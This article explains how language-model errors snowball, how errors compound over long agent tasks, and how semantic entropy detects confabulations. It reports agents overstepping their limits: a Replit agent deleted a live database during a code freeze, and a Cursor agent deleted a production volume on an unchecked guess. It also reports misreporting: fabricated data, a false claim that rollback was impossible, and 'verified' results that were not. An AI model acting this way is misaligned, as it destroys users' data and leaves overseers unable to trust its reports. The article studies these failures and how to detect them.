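A model will sometimes defend a false statement that it would reject in another conversation. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always answered yes or no first and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but when asked separately it recognised that 13 was not a factor. In fresh sessions, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own false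 justifications as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. Asking the models to reason before answering greatly reduced wrong answers, but in about 95 percent of those that remained, GPT-4 still gave a justification that it recognised as false when asked separately.

Those models are now old, and later results for newer ones are mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. Most got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger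 models were no less affected. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show this effect.

That is encouraging for agents built on thinking models, but a running total is unusually easy to correct because all the numbers needed are in the context. The refund agent could only have learned the 30-day rule by looking it up.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar effect within single long answers from small open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In an eight-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models still generally made fewer unsupported claims overall. Semantic entropy was about 30 percent lower for fabrications that directly followed another than for the first in a run, which makes the later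 ones harder to detect with that measure.

Agents can also fail to use evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues found that in 72 percent of failed runs, something contradicted the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, this evidence was in an agent's input but no agent acted on it. In one, a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 31 percent of all the failed runs, an agent or tool detected a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. These figures come only from failed runs, which would exclude most runs where an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered, so they don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

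Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It had received two earlier observations showing that something was wrong, but it never checked who had received the message.

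### The arithmetic of many steps

A common way to estimate the risk of a long task is to multiply the chances of getting each step right. If each step has an independent probability p of being correct, the probability of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 98 percent per step, an agent has about a 67 percent chance of completing 20 steps correctly. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). Small improvements per step can greatly extend the tasks an agent can finish. An agent that is 98 percent reliable per step has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error, while one that is 99 percent reliable has an even chance of completing about 69.

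The calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that no error is ever corrected. Both assumptions can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten but gets only 80 percent of steps right on the tenth. It averages 98 percent accuracy per step, yet it completes about 90 percent of 20-step tasks without an error. Its failures all occur in one kind of task, which a company might be able to identify and give to a person.

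An agent's chance of success also depends on how often it recovers from errors. If the agent in the original calculation corrects half its errors before they do harm, its chance of success over 20 steps rises from 67 to 82 percent, and if it corrects nine in ten, to 96 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. An agent that writes faulty code will often see an error message, but the refund agent received no sign that its policy was wrong.

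Measured success rates don't follow the simple formula closely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 episodes and reports that for most of them, success fell faster with task length than independent errors would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76 percent of short tasks, which implies 33 percent on tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22 percent of those. The average over all ten models, however, fell more slowly than predicted. It was also 76 percent on short tasks, which implies about 34 percent on the long ones, but the observed figure was 50.5 percent. Raising an average to a power is only a rough check, but it suggests that the faster decline is far from universal.

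In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that METR's data on AI agents roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This suggested to him that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If some tasks are harder than others, they tend to fail early, so the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Running each task twice gives more information, because if the risk within a task is constant, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. For five leading models in an older release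 of METR's data, both runs succeeded more often than that. This could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. The result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a newer release it also depends on how METR obtained those times.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all code changes, but the agent deleted his live database. SFist (2025) reports his claim that it then fabricated reports and user data. The agent also told him he could not restore the database with Replit's rollback function. Lemkin tried anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given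 up on data he could still recover.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent. Many people described the false reports as lies or a cover-up, and the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but neither description establishes what caused them. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer about the rollback or not known which recovery options existed.

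In a similar case in April 2026, the agent's false assumption came before the deletion. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using Cursor's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, whose account Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy used for testing, and had not checked. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also erased the recent backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane said his customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect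 their cars. Railway later restored the data.

Much of this account rests on the agent's own explanation, which Landymore warns is not wholly reliable. Such an explanation is generated text and can be false. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources, but in the explanation quoted in the same article, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's record of the deletion request would be better evidence of what the agent did, though it would not show why.

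## How semantic entropy is computed

The refund agent wrote "60 days" in its plan once, so a reader can't tell whether the model would have given the same number on another try. To compute semantic entropy, software asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024.

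### Why ordinary entropy fails

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For ten equally likely outcomes, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

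A language model assigns a probability to every string of tokens it could write. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of those strings, computed after adding together the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 nats, which reflects real uncertainty about the city. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy of the strings is still 0.94, even though two of them now name the same city. Adding the probabilities of those two strings gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

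The problem grows with the length of the answer, because a sentence has many more paraphrases than a single word. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, which sector of construction covers refineries and manufacturing plants. The model generated several differently worded sentences that all gave the answer "industrial". Entropy over strings wrongly classed this as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

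### Sampling the answers

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers from one model at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They prompt the model for one brief but complete sentence. They also exclude unlikely tokens from each draw with top-K sampling (K = 50), which keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling (P = 0.9), which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

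These cut-offs keep stray words out of the answers, but they can also hide a small amount of uncertainty. If a model gives "C" a probability of 0.92 and "D" 0.08 at the last letter of the sotorasib answer, nucleus sampling leaves only "C", and "D" will not appear however many answers the software samples.

The researchers also draw one separate answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt. They mark this answer as right or wrong when they test the method, but they don't use it to compute the entropy. The entropy therefore describes the question more than any particular answer to it. With the scores invented earlier for the sotorasib example, "C" has a 73 percent chance at temperature 1 and the entropy is 0.58 nats. At temperature 0.1, the model would write "C" more than 99.9 percent of the time. A company that acted on the entropy would then send a correct answer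 for checking.

Low sampling temperatures produce too little variety to reveal the model's uncertainty, while high ones produce nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers to questions about a supplied passage were jumbles of words from the passage, and the software correctly classified only 61 percent of answer pairs as having the same or different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues, working with newer models, did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

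Using ten answers per question is also a compromise. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and gained little beyond ten. In a blog post about the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues say that about five is plenty.

### Clustering by meaning

The software puts two answers in the same meaning cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

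The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster.
3. Use a language model to judge whether the old answer entails the new one, and whether the new one entails the old.
4. If both are true, add the new answer to that cluster. Otherwise, try the next cluster.
5. If no cluster matches, start a new one. Repeat from step 2 until every answer is in a cluster.

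Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with up to two entailment judgements per comparison. By the blog post's estimate, sampling and comparing the answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked the method against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two question sets. It correctly judged whether two answers meant the same thing in 93 percent of cases for trivia questions and about 95 percent for questions about a supplied passage. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, prompted to choose between the same three labels, because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. They also found that comparing two answers was generally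 much easier for a model than answering the original question, so a current model should do at least as well as GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster saves computation, but it assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models don't always satisfy this assumption. Suppose a model matches "about a month" with both "30 days" and "four weeks", but does not match "30 days" with "four weeks". If "about a month" comes first, all three answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "30 days" comes first, "four weeks" ends up alone, and counting the answers in each cluster gives an entropy of 0.64 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, though they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the clusters.

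They also found that OPT-30B, a Meta model from 2022, produced more clusters when it was wrong. Its ten answers to each trivia question had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings on questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right.

### From clusters to a score

The standard version of semantic entropy uses the model's token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers have lower probabilities even if the model is equally sure of each token. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while fifteen give 0.21. To remove this effect, the software averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them:

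q(s) = exp[(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)]

Here N is the number of tokens in answer s. Both the short answer and the long one now get 0.9. This step, called length normalisation, amounts to assuming that the model's uncertainty does not depend on how long its answer is. Farquhar and colleagues say it has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues found that it made a large difference on a question set with both short and long answers, and none on trivia questions, where nearly all the answers were a few words long.

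The software then adds up the values of q in each cluster and divides by the total over all the sampled answers:

P(Cᵢ) = (sum of q in cluster i) / (sum of q over all answers)

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

The division is necessary because length-normalised values no longer behave like probabilities. For instance, six answers at 0.9 each add up to 5.4, but a probability can't be more than 1.

Suppose the software prompts the refund agent's model for the number of days customers have to return goods and gets ten differently worded answers. Six give 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 14. If q is 0.9 for each 30-day answer, 0.7 for each 60-day answer and 0.5 for the 14-day answer, adding up q within each cluster gives 5.4, 2.1 and 0.5. Dividing each sum by the total of 8 gives 0.675, 0.2625 and 0.0625, and the semantic entropy is 0.79 nats.

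The last step in the 2023 paper was instead to take the plain average of −ln P(Cᵢ) over the clusters, so a cluster with one stray answer counted as much as a cluster with nine. For the two clusters in the Paris and London example, this average is 1.20, although the entropy is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting each cluster by its probability gave much better results. They also fixed bugs in the code that had made the 2023 results much worse. The *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* module in LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures, still offers the 2023 average as one option and a later estimator as another, so two tools can give different semantic entropies for the same ten answers.

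### The version that only counts

Some models do not give users access to token probabilities, and GPT-4 was one of them at the time of the 2024 study. Farquhar and colleagues therefore devised a discrete version, in which P(Cᵢ) is the share of sampled answers that fall in cluster i. This version needs only the text of the answers, and they found it performed about as well as the standard one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, classes semantic entropy among the methods that require probabilities, but only the standard version requires them.

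For the ten answers about returns, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The table compares this set of ten answers with others. The entropy over strings weights each sampled answer equally and counts answers as the same only if they match exactly. The correct answer for the imaginary shop is 30 days.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
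|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings: six say 30 days, three 60, one 14 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten wordings, all saying 30 days | 2.30 | 0 |
| Ten wordings, each with a different number of days | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The same sentence ten times, saying 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence ten times, saying 60 days | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a self-consistent error. It has the lowest possible score because no step in the calculation checks whether an answer is true. For the same reason, the score can't identify the correct cluster. If six answers had said 60 days and three had said 30, the entropy would still be 0.90.

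A score is also hard to interpret without its unit, which depends on the base of the logarithm. *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (Schrier, 2024), a chemist's step-by-step reconstruction of the discrete version, uses base-10 logarithms for short answers because a worked example in the original 2024 paper's supplement does. With base 10, the score in the first row of the table would be 0.39 instead of 0.90. Anyone who copies a threshold from one program to another has to check which base each program uses.

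### Meanings that ten answers miss

Ten answers may not include every meaning the model could produce. Suppose it outputs 30 days with probability 0.8 and 60 days with probability 0.2. The true entropy is 0.50 nats, but about one time in nine all ten answers will be 30 days and the discrete score will be 0.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the discrete version does underestimate entropy on average. They tested five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so they used the standard version with 100 answers as a stand-in and compared it with estimates from ten answers.

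The correction by McCabe and colleagues uses the same idea as the bird species example in the argument about rare facts. In the returns example, one answer in ten is alone in its cluster, which suggests that about a tenth of any further answers would bring a new meaning. An existing formula from ecology uses this share to scale down the probabilities of the meanings already seen and then allows for the missing ones. It raises the score of the returns example from 0.90 to 1.06. The formula fails when all ten answers differ, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a measure of how strongly the answers entail one another. On biomedical questions, the discrete score had a mean squared error between 1.6 and 2.0, depending on the model, and their corrected score had one between 0.7 and 0.8.

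Counting lone answers does not help if all ten samples agree, because there are then no lone answers to count.

### Longer passages

Two versions of a paragraph may agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence doesn't solve this, because a model writing a biography may describe the person's family next in one version and their profession in another. The variation would then reflect the order of the facts more than the model's uncertainty about them.

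Farquhar and colleagues worked around this with GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Their method works backwards from each claim to questions:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without using the specific facts in it.
3. The model that wrote the passage answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
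4. For each question, the software clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which were false. Each biography had about seven claims, so checking one takes nearly 130 new answers.

Suppose an agent's summary of a shop's rules includes the claim "The shop accepts returns within 60 days". For brevity, this example uses two questions instead of six. The first question is how long customers have to return goods, and the model answers "30 days", "60 days" and "14 days". Together with the original claim, these answers form clusters of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. The second question is what customers can do if they change their minds, and the model answers "return the goods" three times. These answers are compatible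 with the original claim, so they form one cluster with it and the entropy is 0. The claim's score is the average, 0.52. The second question was not about the doubtful part of the claim, the number of days, so including it halved the score. Farquhar and colleagues say that badly targeted questions are the main source of errors in the procedure, and they generate the six questions in two batches of three to cover more of each claim.

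Two rules differ in this setting. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so if more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software gives that question the maximum entropy. The software also goes back to using DeBERTa to compare answers, with a looser test because DeBERTa tends to miss some entailments. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "return the goods" can match a claim that also mentions 60 days.

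The entropy should be computed separately for each question. Schrier tried the procedure on a GPT-4o biography of himself, but pooled the answers to all six questions about one claim, that he is a professor of chemistry at Fordham University. "Fordham University", "Chemistry" and "Professor" fell into different clusters, although they were compatible answers to different questions, and the score came to 1.56 nats. Keeping his clusters but grouping the same 24 answers by question gives an average of 0.42 nats. Part of the drop occurs because four answers can't fall into as many clusters as 24 can. Some of the remaining disagreement was real, since the model twice placed him at Haverford College.

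An open software library from the American healthcare company CVS Health implements this method. Its guide, *Claim-QA Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, describes the same sequence of claims, questions and new answers. The library also offers measures of consistency other than entropy.

### When clustering goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it correctly answered "1 October 1998". Of the three sampled answers they print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way entailment test put them in separate clusters. Semantic entropy then wrongly classed the correct answer as a confabulation, while entropy over strings classified it correctly.

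The relaxed test from the long-text version would put the full date and the year in the same cluster, since one entails the other and they don't conflict. But it can also hide a real disagreement, because the software compares each new answer only with the first member of a cluster. If "in 1998" comes first, both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" would join its cluster, and the contradiction between them would add nothing to the entropy.

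Hedging can also split a cluster. When Schrier asked GPT-4o who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue in the Bronx, three of the ten answers named Full Moon Pizzeria. One of these began "opinions vary", and the software put it in a separate cluster. It also separated two answers that named Zero Otto Nove, apparently because one said "widely acclaimed" and the other "many people say". The score was 2.16 nats, and merging the answers that named the same single restaurant would have lowered it to 1.83. That is still high, even though the restaurants all exist and the question is a matter of taste. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to distinguish uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, so a question with many acceptable answers can score as high as one the model has no information about.

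Clustering can also merge answers that it should keep apart, which lowers the entropy and may hide a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues found a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Only "brain" is right, because the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. The difference would not matter for many other questions.

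Researchers recommend that anyone using semantic entropy in production check real examples from their own application, because what counts as the same answer depends on what the agent will do with it. An agent writing a short history of British television can treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as equivalent, but one checking whether a contract had expired by that October needs the full date.

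## Which wrong answers semantic entropy catches and which it misses

Semantic entropy can find errors only if a model's wrong answers vary more in meaning than its right ones. In the first large tests, in 2024, they usually did. Tests on newer models and other kinds of tasks have given weaker results, and the method misses almost all errors that a model repeats every time.

### The 2024 experiments

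Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used five question sets, each with 400 test questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths. This gave 30 pairs of model and question set. The model answered each question in one sentence, and GPT-4 checked the answer against a reference answer. Four detectors then scored how suspect each answer was.

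| Detector | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| Asking the model | The probability it gives to "True" when shown its answer and the samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | Sampled answers, not grouped by meaning | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal state, with labelled right and wrong answers to learn from | 0.687 |

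A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 is useful but misses many errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 20 percent of the right answers would catch about 62 percent of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 answers with 50 errors, it would catch 31 errors, miss 19 and wrongly flag 190 right answers.

Semantic entropy performed about equally well on every family and size of model, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. The trained classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Most companies would face that problem, since their customers ask questions that nobody has labelled in advance. Asking the model worked better in larger models, and the researchers thought it might catch up with semantic entropy in very capable ones.

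The method works best on questions where the model has little information about the answer. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered that it inhibits a pathway called mTOR. Three more samples each gave a different function: regulating the cell's internal skeleton, blocking an enzyme involved in cell division, and controlling the breakdown of fats in the liver. STARD10 actually transports lipids. Each answer was specific and fluent, but they contradicted one another, so the entropy was high.

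Some of the questions came with a passage that contained the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The results therefore apply to models answering from memory, and are little evidence of how a support agent performs when it has been given the right policy page.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on the claims in the GPT-4 biographies. It had a clearly higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without showing it alternative answers. The researchers also discarded the most suspect claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. The remaining claims were most accurate with semantic entropy until about 20 percent had been discarded. Beyond that, asking GPT-4 and showing it the alternatives did slightly better, but there were only 45 false claims, so a small difference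 could easily be due to chance.

### How grading affects the figures

To calculate AUROC, a person or program must first decide which answers are wrong. A common automatic method uses a score called F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its five words (ignoring "the") matches. F1 is 0.33, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the program marks a correct answer wrong.

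Grading errors like this can make a poor detector look good. If the grading program marks answers wrong because they are long, a detector that flags long answers will score well. Farquhar and colleagues used word overlap to grade only answers of a few words. They used GPT-4 to grade sentences, because the overlap with a short reference was always too small, and checked its grades by hand.

A language model is a better grader, but its mistakes may still make semantic entropy look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model being tested sometimes adds a correct detail that the reference answer lacks. A strict grader could mark the fuller answer wrong, and a strict entailment test could put it in a separate cluster, which raises the entropy. The evaluation would then count a correct answer as an error that semantic entropy detected.

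To check for this kind of problem, Tan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B grade the answers, and its grades differed from a human's on only one of 300. That is reassuring for short factual questions, but long summaries and code are much harder to grade.

### Newer benchmarks

Semantic entropy did considerably worse in OpenHalDet, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues that gives its detectors the same tests on 17 data sets. The table averages its results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model, so it needs no extra samples. SelfCheckGPT checks whether sampled answers contradict the main one. SAPLMA, in the last column, is a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

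| Task | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Writing from retrieved documents | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Summarising | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Maths | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Writing code | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Calling tools | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

On questions, semantic entropy scores about 0.15 lower than in the 2024 experiments. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flagged 20 percent of right answers would now catch only about 37 percent of wrong ones. It did even worse on two Qwen3 models, with 0.59 on questions for each. (Four of the eight perplexity figures for Qwen3-8B match those of another detector to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so the comparison with perplexity is safer on the Llama models.)

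Part of the drop probably comes from how Li and colleagues ran the test. They drew five samples per question instead of ten, and they included multiple-choice questions, which the 2024 study did not. They also scored each response as a whole. Whole-response scoring matters most in maths, where they told the models to reason step by step. Two correct solutions may reach the same number by different routes without entailing each other, in which case they count as different meanings. In the 2024 experiments, the models answered the maths problems in a single sentence.

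SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and did much better in maths, so the samples contained information that semantic entropy didn't use. One likely reason is that SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the answer being tested. If four samples say 12 and one says 15, the entropy is the same whether the answer being tested is 12 or 15, but SelfCheckGPT would rate 15 as much more likely to be wrong.

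The tool-calling results are the closest to an agent's work. The model read a user's request and a list of available tools, then had to write the correct call in a structured format. A clustering method designed for sentences is hard to apply here, because two calls can be identical except for one digit in an order number. Perplexity was a better guide to wrong calls than semantic entropy for both Llama models, though only slightly for the smaller one. The trained classifier did best, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal state.

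In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), semantic entropy tended to give correct responses higher scores than hallucinated ones, the opposite of what a hallucination detector should do. Two of the other five methods did the same. The test used 600 responses from four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688.

Combining subjects might explain some of this. The share of hallucinated responses varied 37-fold between the three subject areas in Cherif's benchmark. Suppose one area has few errors but its questions allow many correct answers, while another has many errors and short, uniform answers. Semantic entropy could rank answers correctly within each area and still rank them backwards when the two are combined. Reversing the scores would help only someone who already had enough labelled answers to know the ranking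 was backwards. The models are also far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so the result is better treated as a reason to test a detector on the actual model and task than as a general judgement of the method.

### Errors that the model repeats

Tan and colleagues tested separately how well detectors tell right answers from inconsistent errors, which change between samples, and from self-consistent errors, which don't. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA for trivia and SciQ for science.

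Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The table averages the results over the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
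| Trained probe plus a second model's probe | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. All the samples for such an error share one meaning, so its entropy should be about 0. No right answer can score lower than 0, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. If 90 percent of right answers also score 0 and the rest score higher, the AUROC is 0.45. It can exceed 0.5 only if some self-consistent errors get a positive score, which can happen if the ten answers used for the entropy, or the entailment judgements on them, differ from those used to classify the error.

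The definition also helps semantic entropy on inconsistent errors, because each involves at least one disagreement. In practice, a company would encounter both kinds of error together, so neither figure is the one it would see. If both tests use the same right answers, the combined AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. With 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, it would be about 0.84 if one error in ten were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were.

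Token probability, asking the model and the trained probe also did worse on self-consistent errors. The definition doesn't explain this, because these detectors don't compare samples. When a model repeats an error, it also tends to give the error a high probability and rate it as true, and even its internal state looks more like that of a correct answer.

### Looking at the answer with a second model

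The probe in these experiments is a small neural network that reads a model's internal state at the last token of the answer and predicts whether the answer is wrong. The figures in the table are for probes trained on one question set and tested on the other. Tan and colleagues then added a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't write an answer itself. Another probe reads the second model's internal state, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' outputs. This needs only one pass through the second model, so it takes far less computation than generating ten new answers.

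The second model helps because different models often make different self-consistent errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. That figure may overstate the benefit of a second model, since Llama is five times as large and could probably answer many of the questions correctly. Two models of similar size, trained on much the same web pages, could share more errors.

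A larger second model also gave better results. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science, that model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825 when trained and tested on the same question set. Adding the three-billion-parameter model from the same family raised this to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of about the same size raised it to 0.845. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869, but the best weighting gave Qwen2.5-7B's probe zero weight, so that score came entirely from the larger model.

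A company that can access its models only through a commercial API cannot use this method on them, because the probe needs a model's internal state. It can use the probe with a second, open model instead, but someone still has to collect labelled answers to train it.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

A self-consistent error might mean that the model learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors with a different cause. They selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once at temperature zero and five times with sampling. They then added text before the same questions and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly.

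The extra text was harmless and contained nothing false about the subject. In one version, the user wrote in a childlike tone about a big school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a test, and the text included deliberate spelling mistakes and advice that guessing was better than leaving a blank. The researchers measured the model's certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.

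Between 10 and 40 percent of the resulting errors were on the "certain" side of the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. The models were from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families and had up to 27 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to increase its confidence in its wrong answers. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

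An imperfect detector will misclassify some errors at any threshold, so these percentages are less striking than they seem. Simhi and colleagues also used the unweighted 2023 formula for semantic entropy, and the 2024 formula might misclassify fewer errors.

The better evidence is that the same questions tended to produce confident errors under both kinds of extra text. When the researchers measured certainty by semantic entropy, 7 to 27 percent of the questions with confident errors in at least one setting had them in both, depending on the model and question set. For equally large random selections of errors, the overlap was 3 to 11 percent. The observed overlap was higher in every case, so these errors are not just noise.

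Agents work with a lot of surrounding text, including instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents, so this kind of error could matter more for them than for a simple chatbot. A possible remedy is to ask the question again without that text, which would usually have produced the right answer in this experiment because the models had the relevant knowledge. However, the ten samples for semantic entropy normally all come from the same prompt, so if the prompt causes the error, all ten may contain it.

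### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

An agent's own earlier text can have a similar effect. In the refund example, the agent wrote "60 days" in its plan without looking up the rule. Suppose that before writing the plan, the model would have given the mix of 30-, 60- and 14-day answers whose entropy was 0.90 nats. Once the plan is in the context, all ten sampled answers may well be 60 days. The entropy then falls to 0, although the model has received no new information about the shop.

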